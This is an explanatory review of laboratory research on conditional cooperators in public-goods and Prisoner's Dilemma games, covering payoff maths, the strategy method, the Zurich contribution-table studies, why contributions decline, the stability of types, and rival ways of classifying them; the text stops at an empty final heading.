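# Conditional cooperators in public-goods and Prisoner's Dilemma experiments: how they are identified, exploited and matched with one another

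## The two games and three meanings of conditional cooperation

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by not cooperating, although everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated. Overfishing and tax evasion are examples. Economists and psychologists study these dilemmas in the laboratory by having volunteers play simple games for real money. Some volunteers never cooperate. Many others cooperate only as long as other people do, or as long as they expect them to. Researchers call these people conditional cooperators, but they have used the label for at least three different things, and a person can fit one of the descriptions without fitting the other two.

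Much of the evidence comes from two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Theorists write the payoffs as T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. Most theorists also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, a review of theory and experiments, give the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 as a common baseline. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

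| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. A player who cares only about money therefore defects whatever she expects her partner to do, and two such players earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

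The public-goods game spreads the same conflict over a group. In the standard form that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, adopted, four people receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Member i, who contributes g_i tokens, earns

π_i = 20 − g_i + 0.4 × (g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4).

The 0.4 is the marginal return, the amount that every member, including the contributor, receives from one token in the project. A contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, who therefore loses 0.6. Everyone earns 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everybody contributes everything. If three people contribute everything and the fourth keeps everything, the three earn 24 each and the fourth earns 44. Because the loss of 0.6 per token does not depend on what the others do, a money-maximiser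 in a single play contributes nothing, however generous they expect the group to be.

In a public-goods game with n members, contributing is a loss for the individual if the marginal return is below 1 and a gain for the group if it is above 1/n. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, shows that with two players, a marginal return of 0.75 and a choice between all and nothing, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma (in his example, payoffs of 7, 6, 4 and 3). Two differences matter for what follows. Public-goods players can contribute part of their money, so they can match others partly. And in a group, someone who stops contributing because of one free rider also hurts the members who were still contributing, whereas in a pair the loss falls only on the defector.

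### When cooperation pays

In a one-shot game the players meet only once, and each earns more by defecting, whatever the others do. Repeating the game can change this, depending on what the players know about when it will end.

Suppose two people know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Money-maximisers defect in round ten because no later rounds remain for their choice to affect. Both know this will happen whatever they do in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, requires each player to be sure that the other is a money-maximiser. Rossetti and Hilbe point to a 1982 model by David Kreps and colleagues in which even a small chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator can make early cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player.

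In an indefinitely repeated game nobody knows which round will be the last. After each round the game continues with a fixed probability δ, so that with δ = 0.75 a pair expects to play four rounds. Backward induction has no last round to start from, and players can reward and punish each other. A strategy in such a game is a complete plan, a rule for what to do after any possible history. Three of these rules recur throughout the experimental literature:

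- A player using Always Defect never cooperates.
- A player using Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.
- A player using Grim cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for good.

Against a Grim player, and with the payoffs above, steady cooperation earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the general condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A Tit-for-Tat player is more forgiving and so easier to exploit. One can defect, cooperate while being punished in the next round, and then defect again, earning 5 and 0 in alternate rounds. Steady cooperation does at least as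 well as that pattern only if δ is at least 2/3.

With δ = 0 the game is one-shot and neither condition holds, so a money-maximiser can have reason to cooperate only if the game may continue. Even then, mutual defection is an equilibrium (a pair of plans from which neither player gains by departing alone) at any δ, because the best reply to someone who always defects is to defect. A player who thinks the partner equally likely to be using Grim or Always Defect can expect to earn more by cooperating only if δ is at least 0.6. Cooperation in a repeated game therefore depends on what each player believes about the other, even when both are purely selfish.

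### The puzzle of declining contributions

Groups in public-goods experiments contribute more than money-maximisers would. Ledyard reports that contributions are generally 40 to 60 per cent of what would be best for the group, with some people giving everything, some nothing and many something in between. Contributions fall when the same people play for several rounds. Ledyard calls this decay "indisputable" for games in which contributing nothing is the selfish choice, though he lists a few exceptions, including groups of 40 and of 100.

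He considers two explanations, neither of which fits the evidence well. People may begin confused and learn that free riding pays, or they may understand the game from the start and contribute early strategically, to keep others contributing while there are rounds left. But contributions also decline when the experimenter reshuffles the groups after every round, which leaves little to gain from encouraging others. And they recover when a group restarts the game. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) treats this recovery as inconsistent with learning alone, since people who had learned to free ride should continue to do so.

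Conditional cooperation could also explain why contributions fall. If many people give only as long as others give, a few low contributions can pull down the rest, even if nobody is confused or calculating about future rounds. Whether this explanation works depends on what exactly conditional cooperators are doing.

### Preference, belief and strategy

One meaning is a preference for matching. Fischbacher and colleagues define conditional cooperators as people who are willing to contribute more the more others contribute. They look for them in a game that strangers play only once, where nobody can build a reputation, so people whose contributions rise with those of others must be giving up money for some other reason. A free rider contributes nothing whatever the others contribute, as a money-maximiser would, and an unconditional cooperator always contributes the same positive amount. Fischbacher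 and colleagues leave the motive for matching open, since it could be a dislike of unequal outcomes or a wish to repay kindness. They regard the pattern as an "unambiguous measure" of willingness to cooperate conditionally, but that holds only if the participants understood that each token they contributed lost them money, which later researchers have disputed.

In its second meaning, conditional cooperation is a response to beliefs about what others will contribute. Everyone in the ordinary public-goods game contributes at the same time, so people can match only what they expect others to give. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010) describes conditional cooperators as people whose contributions are positively correlated with their beliefs about the group's average. This correlation is limited evidence of a preference for matching, because causation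 could run the other way. People who have already decided to be generous may expect generosity from others. Contributions also depend on both preferences and beliefs, so someone who strongly wants to match others but expects them to give nothing will give nothing and look exactly like a free rider. Fischbacher and Gächter separate the two by measuring both. If a person has stated that she would give y tokens when the others give x on average, and she now expects them to give x, then her stated preference predicts a contribution of y.

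Conditional cooperation can also mean a strategy in a repeated game, such as Tit-for-Tat or Grim, that responds to the partner's past moves. A selfish player can use such a strategy. With δ = 0.75, a player who cares only about her own earnings and believes her partner is playing Tit-for-Tat will cooperate in every round. In a single anonymous game, the same player would contribute nothing, whatever the others contributed. She would therefore count as a conditional cooperator in the repeated game and a free rider in the one-shot game, even though her preferences are the same in both.

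Experiments differ in which of the three meanings they measure. Those that ask for conditional choices in a single play aim to measure the preference, as do one-shot sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Repeated public-goods games that also ask players about their expectations measure the response to belief. Indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas yield strategies, and a player's record of cooperation in one of them is very weak evidence of what she would do for a stranger she will never meet again.

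As Rossetti and Hilbe note, two players who cooperate in every round may be using Tit-for-Tat, Grim or unconditional cooperation, and their moves are identical in each case. The strategies can be told apart only after a defection. If the partner defects once, an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating, a Tit-for-Tat player defects until the partner cooperates again, and a Grim player defects in every later round. Mistakes are therefore useful to the researcher, although they can greatly reduce the players' payoffs. If one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and the two can keep taking turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern.

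### Asking people in advance

Experimenters usually uncover hidden plans by asking subjects for them. Under direct response, which is ordinary play, a subject reacts only to what has actually happened. Under the strategy method, she states in advance what she would do in each possible situation, and one situation then counts for payment. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace the idea to the German economist Reinhard Selten, who in 1967 had subjects gain experience by playing a game and then write out a complete strategy. Most experimenters now skip the initial practice. In a public-goods game, the subject fills in a table showing how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution of the others. In a repeated game, the possible histories are too many to list, so experimenters offer a menu of strategies or ask only for a response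 to each outcome of the previous round. They then risk missing a rule that subjects would have used if it had been offered.

The strategy method can yield much more data than direct response. If one first mover in ten cooperates, direct response shows how second movers treat cooperation in only a tenth of the pairs. The strategy method shows how every second mover would respond to both cooperation and defection, and comparing those two responses is how a conditional cooperator is defined.

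The standing objection to the strategy method is that a choice about a hypothetical situation is "too psychologically cold" to stand in for a reaction to a real one. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the strategy method with direct response. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine were mixed. The differences were clearest for punishment, which subjects inflicted much less under the strategy method. Whenever a change in the game had an effect under the strategy method, it also had one under direct response. The tally is only partly reassuring, because studies too small to detect a difference are counted as finding none.

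Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, argue that the strategy and direct-response methods are equivalent in monetary terms but not necessarily in terms of what participants care about, which is a serious problem when the experiment is meant to measure what they care about. Chen and Roel (2019), in *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, a plan registered before the experiment began, describe two possible errors under the strategy method. A person who expects selfishness may fail to imagine the alternative properly and answer selfishly throughout, or she may promise kindness in situations she thinks unlikely, where it probably won't cost her money. The published results, in *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), come from more than 8,000 online participants and are somewhat reassuring. Second movers in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma rewarded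 cooperation about as often under either method, but rewarded defection less often under the strategy method, which suggests they made fewer mistakes.

That comparison holds the order of moves fixed. Moving from simultaneous play to conditional questions is a bigger step, and the experiments in *Norm shifts under the strategy method* suggest that it changes the norm people apply. In simultaneous choice the salient norm is to give half, whereas conditional questions make matching others more salient. This change lowers cooperation among conditional cooperators who expect little of others, because those who would have given half out of fairness now see a low contribution and match it. Some of the matching in a contribution table may therefore result from the conditional form of the questions.

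## The Zurich contribution table: identifying conditional cooperators and predicting the decline

Before 2001, researchers had mostly inferred conditional cooperation from patterns in ordinary play, but Fischbacher and colleagues asked people about it directly. They recruited 44 first-year non-economics students at the University of Zurich and had them play the four-person public-goods game once, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4. Before playing, all the students solved ten required control questions about the payoffs.

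Each student then made two decisions without knowing anyone else's. The unconditional contribution was how many tokens to put in the project. In the contribution table, students entered how many tokens they would contribute for each whole-number average, from 0 to 20, that the other three members might contribute. They had no time limit.

### Making every answer count

Any of the 21 answers in a participant's table could become a real contribution, which gave participants a financial reason to take the questions seriously. After everybody had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to select one member of each group. The other three members made their unconditional contributions, and the selected member contributed the amount she had entered in her table for the rounded average of those three.

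In the paper's example, the four members have chosen unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the die picks the fourth member. The other three contribute 6 on average. If she entered 5 in the row for 6, she contributes 5 instead of her unconditional 10. The project then holds 4 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 23 tokens and pays everyone 0.4 × 23 = 9.2. The first three members earn 25.2, 23.2 and 21.2 tokens, and the fourth earns 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2. If she had entered 0 in that row, she would have earned 27.2, which is 3 more, and the others would each have earned 2 less.

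A student filling in the table does not know whether it will count or, if it does, which row will apply. She does know that if it counts, the other three have already chosen their contributions, so her entries cannot influence them. A student who only wants to maximise her earnings therefore enters 0 in all 21 rows, and positive entries cannot be explained by what a student expects the others to contribute.

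Unconditional contributions are a slightly less clean measure of preferences, because the three people who make them in effect move before the fourth. Fischbacher and colleagues note that a selfish player might contribute something in the hope that the fourth member is a conditional cooperator. The incentive is weak, though, because a player must contribute three tokens, at a net cost of 1.8, to raise the average of the three by one. A fourth member who matches the average exactly then adds one token, which returns 0.4 to the player.

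Some rows are also much less likely to count than others. The students' unconditional contributions averaged 6.7 tokens, so hardly anyone would have had to contribute what they entered for an average of 19. The table lists only the average contribution of the other members, so three people who give 6 each fall in the same row as one who gives 18 and two who give nothing, though a conditional cooperator may well feel differently about those two groups.

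### What the 44 students entered

Averaged over all the students, the entries rise with the contributions of others, even though everyone knew that the game would not be repeated. Individual tables differed a great deal:

| Type | Students | Entries in the table | Mean unconditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 (50%) | Rise with the others' average | 8.4 |
| Free riders | 13 (30%) | 0 in every row | 2.0 |
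| Triangle contributors | 6 (14%) | Close to matching up to about 10, then falling | 9.0 |
| Others | 3 (7%) | One student gave 1 token throughout; two had no clear pattern | 12.7 |

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators exactly matched the average contribution of the other group members at every level from 0 to 20. Most of the rest gave somewhat less than the average, and only 11.9 per cent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias, and it matters more for the decline of contributions than the number of free riders does.

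With only 44 participants, sampling error alone would allow a true share of conditional cooperators anywhere between about 35 and 65 per cent. Later replications gave a firmer count. Fischbacher and colleagues also had the students fill in the table again afterwards, this time hypothetically, and the answers were almost identical. This suggests that the students had not answered at random, but it is weak evidence on whether experience would change their answers, because they had played no further rounds in between.

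### The downward spiral

Fischbacher and colleagues used these results to propose an explanation for the decline in contributions. For example, a group might have one free rider and three matchers, who each give whatever the other three members gave on average in the previous round. The matchers begin by giving 10. Each then sees two people giving 10 and one giving nothing, an average of 6.7, and gives 6.7 in round two. Their contributions fall by another third in every later round.

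| Round | Each matcher gives | Each matcher earns | Free rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 21.3 | 28.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 20.6 | 23.6 |

In round one the project holds 30 tokens and pays everyone 12, so the free rider earns 20 + 12 = 32 and each matcher 10 + 12 = 22. The free rider's advantage shrinks as the others give less. If she had also given 10, the group would have stayed at 10 and everyone would have earned 26 in every round. Over five rounds she earns 131 tokens by free riding, against 130 by matching. From the sixth round on, her total is lower than if she had matched.

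The three matchers never change their rule, but an observer who saw only round four, when each gives 3 of 20 tokens, might conclude that they had learned to free ride. The speed of the decline depends on who is in the group. With two free riders, each remaining matcher's contribution falls from 10 tokens to 3.3 to 1.1.

Contributions can decline without any free riders. Four people who start at 10 and match each other exactly stay at 10, but if each gives 80 per cent of the others' average contribution in the previous round, contributions fall to 8, 6.4 and 5.1 over the next three rounds. The self-serving bias in the tables is therefore enough to start the decline, and free riders speed it up.

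In 2001 this explanation of the decline was a conjecture. It assumed that people follow their contribution tables when they play, and it did not specify how they form expectations about what others will contribute.

### Joining tables, beliefs and repeated play

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) tested the conjecture by observing the same people in both situations. Their 140 students, again non-economists in Zurich, filled in the contribution table in one part and played ten rounds of the ordinary game in the other. The computer reshuffled the groups of four after every round. In each round the students also stated what they expected the other three to give on average, and earned a small bonus if their estimate was close. Three sessions began with the table and three with the ten rounds.

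Based on their tables, 55 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators, 23 per cent were free riders, 12 per cent were triangle contributors and 10 per cent fitted none of these types. The order of the two parts made no detectable difference. Students who had just watched contributions collapse over ten rounds filled in much the same tables as students who had not yet played. There were 18 free riders among those who had played first and 14 among those who had filled in the table first.

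Contributions fell in all six sessions. A straight line fitted to the data falls by 0.64 tokens a round, from 7.7 in the first round to 2.0 in the tenth. Expectations fell too, and the students nearly always gave less on average than they expected others to give.

To find out how the expectations changed, Fischbacher and Gächter estimated an equation from the students' statements:

belief now = 0.415 × what the others gave last round + 0.569 × own belief last round + 0.118.

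Students thus moved their expectations a little less than halfway toward what they had just seen. The two weights add up to 0.984, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Expectations therefore stay the same if the others keep contributing what was expected, and there is no sign that people grow more pessimistic simply because time passes.

Each student's table and stated belief together predict what she will give in each round. If the tables were perfect guides, this prediction would have a weight of 1 in explaining actual contributions, and the belief would have a weight of 0. The weights were 0.24 on the prediction and 0.67 on the belief, or 0.44 and 0.55 when students whose tables fitted no type were left out. Students therefore gave about half-way between the amount in their tables and the amount they expected others to give, which for most of them meant giving more than the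 table predicted.

This extra generosity faded. Between the first five rounds and the last five, the weight on the table rose from 0.39 to 0.61, while the weight on the belief fell from 0.58 to 0.38. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students may have invested in cooperation early on to keep expectations high across the whole session. The session size makes this more plausible, because with 24 people a player had, by their calculation, a 72 per cent chance of meeting a given other player again. In the regressions, table and belief together account for only about a third of the variation in contributions.

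### How much of the decline comes from imperfect matching

Fischbacher and Gächter then ran simulations to separate the effect of imperfect matching from that of changing beliefs. Computer players took the students' places in the same sequence of groups and started from the students' first-round contributions, about 8 tokens on average. The simulations varied how players form beliefs about others' contributions and how they respond to those beliefs.

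| Players' response to what they expect | They expect whatever the others gave last round | Their expectations adjust slowly, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Match it exactly | Contributions stay at 8 | Contributions stay at about 8 |
| Follow their own tables and beliefs, weighted as estimated | Much faster decline than the real one | Close to the real decline |
| All follow one average table | Much faster decline, which then levels off | Close to the real decline until it levels off near the end |

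The way people form beliefs explains very little of the decline by itself. Even if one takes the 0.984 literally and ignores the small constant, players who gave exactly what they expected others to give would have given 14 per cent less by round ten, or about 7 tokens where they began with 8. The students' trend line had by then fallen to 2. At most a fifth of the decline can therefore come from the way people form beliefs, and the rest comes from their giving less than they expect others to give. Low contributions in one round still lower beliefs, and therefore contributions, in the next, but beliefs adjust slowly, which delayed the collapse.

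Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the simulation's weights from the same ten rounds that it reproduces, which makes its close fit less convincing. Comparing the rows gives better evidence, because they change one assumption at a time and the decline appears only when matching is imperfect.

Their claim that free riders merely speed up the decline rests on the last row, where every player contributes 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token that the others give on average. Starting at 8, players who respond to the previous round go to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1 and settle at 1.7, although none of them is a free rider. But the average behind this rule appears to include the free riders' rows of zeros, so the rule still reflects some free riding. Removing the 32 free riders gives a rule of about 1.24 plus 0.55 for each token, and contributions then go from 8 to 5.6, 4.4 and 3.6 and settle near 2.8. The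 claim mostly holds after this correction, since contributions in a group without free riders would still fall by well over half, though more slowly and to a somewhat higher level.

Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs*, have since combined tables with stated beliefs to study why contributions change with group size and the marginal return. A rival account attributes the decline in contributions to confused players who learn from their earnings. Burton-Chellew and West defend this account in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, using data from 237 published games.

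### Do people do what they put in the table?

If the table measures a lasting disposition, it should also predict what people contribute when they aren't asked conditional questions. In *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) had the same people fill in tables and make ordinary contributions under direct response. People classified as conditional cooperators by their tables also cooperated conditionally in ordinary play, and free riders gave systematically less than everyone else. The two methods agreed well in a one-shot game and in the late rounds of a repeated one. They disagreed mainly in the early rounds, and Fischbacher et al. attribute this to strategic behaviour.

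In the working-paper version, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) report that free riders departed from their tables more systematically than any other type, by contributing in the first half of the repeated game. Classifying players by those early rounds alone would count some free riders as cooperators. The table avoids this mistake because it applies to a game played only once.

*Norm shifts under the strategy method* reports that the tables in the 2012 experiment predicted lower contributions than people actually made, and that the whole gap came from conditional cooperators. The paper's own experiment found the same pattern in a two-person game with a broader sample of 1,088 Germans, who could transfer up to 10 euros to a partner. They transferred 5.94 euros on average, while their tables and beliefs predicted 4.72. Free riders showed no gap, but conditional cooperators transferred about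 1.24 euros more than predicted, most clearly when they expected between 2 and 5 euros from their partner.

The table therefore distinguishes types better than it predicts amounts. If conditional questions make people match low contributions that they would have exceeded in ordinary play, the tables also exaggerate the self-serving bias, the extent to which people contribute less than others. The simulation that tracked the real decline allowed for this because it gave weight to beliefs as well as to the tables, but the single average rule used the tables without adjustment.

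### Conditional cooperators who turn selfish

In all of this work, the students filled in their tables for payment only once or a few times. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, asked 134 people at the University of Trento for new conditional choices in each of ten rounds of a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer none, 50 or all of them, and the partner received three tokens for each one transferred. Each player earned 300 if both transferred everything and 100 if neither transferred anything. If the first mover transferred everything and the second mover transferred nothing, the second mover earned 400 and the first mover earned nothing.

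In every round, each subject chose a move as first mover and a response to each of the three possible first moves. The computer then assigned roles and a new random partner, and subjects saw the outcome. Before the first round, they answered control questions and practised for four rounds against computer players that moved at random.

About two-thirds of the subjects began as conditional cooperators, and payoffs declined in the usual way. But only 26 per cent of subjects kept the same conditional responses for all ten rounds. Andreozzi and colleagues called a subject stable if her type in round one was also her most frequent type in the last five rounds. Of the initial free riders, 77 per cent were stable, compared with 48 per cent of those who matched imperfectly and 30 per cent of those who matched exactly.

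The measure is somewhat strict for exact matchers, since one who later transferred 50 tokens in reply to 100 would also count as unstable. The totals, however, show that most of the unstable ones became free riders. The number of exact matchers fell, the number of free riders rose by a similar amount, and everything else stayed fairly constant. Free riders almost never became conditional cooperators. Falling expectations explain only part of the shift to free riding. Even with beliefs held constant, the odds that a subject would choose a conditional strategy fell by roughly a sixth each round.

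This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the Zurich tables did not change after ten rounds of play. Andreozzi and colleagues can only speculate about the reason. They stress that their subjects made conditional choices ten times and saw the result after each round, whereas the Zurich students did so once. People may learn less about their tables from ordinary play than from using the tables. Matching also costs more in the Trento game, where transferring a token costs the sender a full token, than in the Zurich game, where contributing a token costs 0.6.

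They offer three explanations for the switching. Conditional cooperators may be reciprocating a partner's whole attitude, so they stop rewarding cooperation once they learn that many others would not reward theirs. Or they may be selfish and need a few rounds to notice that rewarding a stranger earns them nothing. Or they may understand this from the start, cooperate while they might still meet the same people in later rounds, and stop as the end approaches.

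The experiment bears directly on the first explanation. In half of the sessions, first movers saw exactly how their partner had responded to every possible move, so they could tell how many of the others were free riders. If this knowledge led subjects to abandon conditional cooperation, those who had it should have switched faster than those who had to guess. They did not, and Andreozzi and colleagues conclude that learning to earn more probably plays the larger part. The design cannot separate this learning from strategic cooperation in early rounds, because subjects gain experience as the end approaches.

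Earlier evidence that the types are stable also looks weaker. Andreozzi and colleagues point out that Muller and colleagues, who elicited preferences in five successive rounds, found a stable distribution of types although almost two-thirds of their subjects changed type at least once. Nearly half did so in a study by Volk and colleagues, which held three sessions over five months. If the changes cancel out, researchers can still estimate how many conditional cooperators a group contains, but the changes are a serious problem for anyone who wants to classify a particular person and predict what she will do later.

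If some conditional cooperators turn into free riders, the spiral explains only part of the decline. Some people give less because others give less, and some because they no longer want to match. Researchers cannot infer the size of each group from the rising weight on the tables in the later Zurich rounds, since fading strategic generosity and slow learning would both produce it. They also cannot find the future switchers by excluding subjects who seem confused. In Trento, the subjects most likely to change had begun by matching every move exactly, whereas confused people might be expected to answer erratically.

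## Counting the types: seventeen replications and rival ways of classifying the same data

To count conditional cooperators, researchers have to agree on how to identify them. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) collected more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications of the Zurich experiment and found that the replications had not always used the same criteria.

Fischbacher and colleagues counted people as conditional cooperators if their entries had a positive Spearman correlation with the others' average, significant at the 1 per cent level. Spearman's coefficient depends only on the order of the entries, so it is high whenever they rise with the average, however small they are. Researchers picked out triangle contributors by eye. A table that climbs to 14 and then drops back to 10 passes the correlation test and also looks like a triangle, so two researchers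 could reasonably label it differently.

Thöni and Volk refined the definitions to settle such cases. They replaced Spearman's coefficient with Pearson's, which also takes account of the size of the entries. Eichenseer and Moser (2019) summarise the new definitions in another paper titled *Conditional cooperation*. A conditional cooperator's entries must rise steadily with the others' average, while the definitions of free riders and triangle contributors are unchanged. Unconditional cooperators, whom Fischbacher and colleagues had left among the "others", become a separate type.

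Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote the pooled shares from this review:

| Type | First 44 Zurich students | Pooled replications |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | 61.3% |
| Free riders | 30% | 19.2% |
| Triangle contributors | 14% | 10.4% |
| Everyone else | 7% | 9.1% |

The original finding replicates well. Conditional cooperation is the most common pattern, free riding is frequent, and Thöni and Volk describe unconditional cooperation as very rare. The share of conditional cooperators was similar in experiments with different group sizes and marginal returns. With 7,000 people, sampling error is about one percentage point either way, and larger uncertainties come from who took part and how researchers classified them.

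*New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) notes that most such studies come from the United States, Britain, Switzerland and Germany, and that most samples are university students or other people who were easy to recruit. The share of conditional cooperators varies a lot between studies. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* reports 43.6 per cent, *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game* 53 per cent of 96 people, and *New Categories* 80.4 per cent of 265 Hungarians. These figures are poor evidence of national differences, because the studies also used different rules and the Hungarians answered an unpaid online questionnaire.

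In the largest test outside the usual samples, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, had 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages play ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five, without a contribution table. Contributions split early into a high path and a low one instead of all declining. Groups in which about 60 per cent of members began by giving more than average were very likely to finish on the high path. When the others in a group gave more in one round, a player gave almost exactly that much more in the next.

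We would expect a response this close to one-for-one if groups stay near their starting level, whereas the Zurich students matched imperfectly and their contributions fell. The villagers' response is an average over everyone, so it doesn't show how many of them were conditional cooperators. Some imperfect matching probably remained, since players moved from the high path to the low one more often than the reverse.

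### One person, several labels

Suppose a subject gives one token for every full five tokens that the others give on average. Her table has 0 in rows 0 to 4, 1 in rows 5 to 9, 2 in rows 10 to 14, 3 in rows 15 to 19, and 4 in the last row. Her entries have a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the others' average, so she is a conditional cooperator under the original Zurich rule. They also never fall as that average rises, so she fits Thöni and Volk's description.

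Other researchers would call her a free rider. *No association between genetic variants in MAOA, OXTR, and AVPR1a*, a study of genes and cooperation, applies that label to anyone who never enters a contribution above 20 per cent of the endowment (4 tokens). *New Categories* applies it to anyone whose contributions always stay below 25 per cent.

Both labels are defensible, since she responds to others but keeps at least four-fifths of her money whatever they do. The choice of label matters for predicting what a group will do. If four people like her start at 10 tokens each, they give 2 each in the second round and nothing in the third. The original rule puts them in the same category as exact matchers, who would stay at 10.

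*New Categories* shows how much this affects a real count. Of the 265 Hungarians, 42.6 per cent matched the others exactly and 16.6 per cent always gave at least as much as the others, so about 59 per cent cooperated by the paper's stricter definition. Another 13.6 per cent, whom the paper calls conditional free riders, responded to others but never gave more than them. Only 138 respondents answered both comprehension questions correctly, but exact matching was, if anything, more common among them, at 55 per cent.

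The share also depends on the game. Eichenseer and Moser had 232 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace, fill in a contribution table and play a one-shot sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. A second mover whose partner had cooperated could cooperate too, which gave both players 20 points, or defect and earn 30 while the partner got nothing.

Thöni and Volk's rule classified 79.3 per cent of these people as conditional cooperators, but only 57.8 per cent cooperated conditionally in the dilemma. Most of the mismatch came from people who were conditional cooperators only in the table. Of the 134 conditional cooperators in the dilemma, 125 were also classified that way in the table, but so were 44 of the 78 people who always defected as second movers.

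Eichenseer and Moser suggest that the longer task may have confused some selfish people, making them look cooperative. Partial matching is another likely reason. In the table, a person can give 5 tokens in return for 10, but in the dilemma she must choose between full cooperation and none, and many partial matchers may choose none.

Two measures can also give similar totals but classify individuals differently. Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia (2026), in *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation*, had 259 students in Verona make choices in a hypothetical sequential Prisoner's Dilemma and, at least a week later, in a paid one. Conditional cooperators made up 82.6 per cent of the sample the first time and 78.0 per cent the second, and 72 per cent of students kept the same type. Because conditional cooperators were so common on both occasions, randomly shuffling the labels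 would have produced about 66 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.18. The hypothetical question is therefore reasonable for estimating the share of conditional cooperators but poor for identifying which individuals belong to that group.

### Grouping tables by their distance from one another

All of these rules start with a researcher's idea of what the types are. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2018), in *Identifying discrete behavioural types*, instead used hierarchical clustering, a standard statistical procedure, to form the groups. They pooled 551 contribution tables from six earlier experiments, all with the same group size and payoffs as the Zurich game. Of the 551 people, 381 had filled in a table that matched nobody else's, so any set of types had to group people whose tables differed.

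Clustering requires a measure of distance. Fallucchi and colleagues took the absolute difference between two people's entries in each row and averaged it over the 21 rows. The invented subject above is on average 1.6 tokens from someone who always enters 0, 3.4 from someone who gives half of what the others give, and 8.4 from an exact matcher. Their method then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, choosing each time the merger that adds least to the squared differences within groups. With four groups, it gave:

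| Group | Typical table | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Own maximisers | Zero, or close to it, in every row | 25.8% |
| Strong conditional cooperators | Match one-for-one, exactly or nearly | 38.8% |
| Weak conditional cooperators | Give about one token for every two | 18.9% |
| Various | Everything else | 16.5% |

The original rules classified 328 subjects in these data, or 59.5 per cent, as conditional cooperators. Clustering put 203 of them in the strong group, 77 in the weak group, 24 in the mixed group and 24 among the own maximisers, where the invented subject would probably also go. Most triangle contributors ended up among the own maximisers or the weak conditional cooperators.

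To compare the two classifications, Fallucchi and colleagues calculated a silhouette index for each person. The index is close to 1 if a person's table is much more like those in her own group than those in the next nearest group, about 0 if it is equally like both, and negative if it is more like those in the other group. The average was 0.17 under the original rules and 0.40 under clustering. The comparison is biased towards clustering, because the index uses the same distance measure as the clustering.

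A better test uses the unconditional contributions, which played no part in the grouping. Own maximisers gave 3.2 tokens on average, weak conditional cooperators 8.2 and strong ones 10.0. By contrast, the original conditional cooperators and triangle contributors did not differ detectably in what they gave. The strong and weak groups therefore differ in more than the slope of their tables. Eichenseer and Moser's data also support the distinction, since about 80 per cent of strong conditional cooperators cooperated conditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with half of the weak ones.

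The disadvantage of clustering is that the boundaries between groups depend on the data, so a person near a boundary could be classified differently depending on who else took part. The strong group made up 40.1 per cent of Eichenseer and Moser's sample but only a quarter of participants in a follow-up, *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (2022), by Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy.

### Inferring types from repeated play

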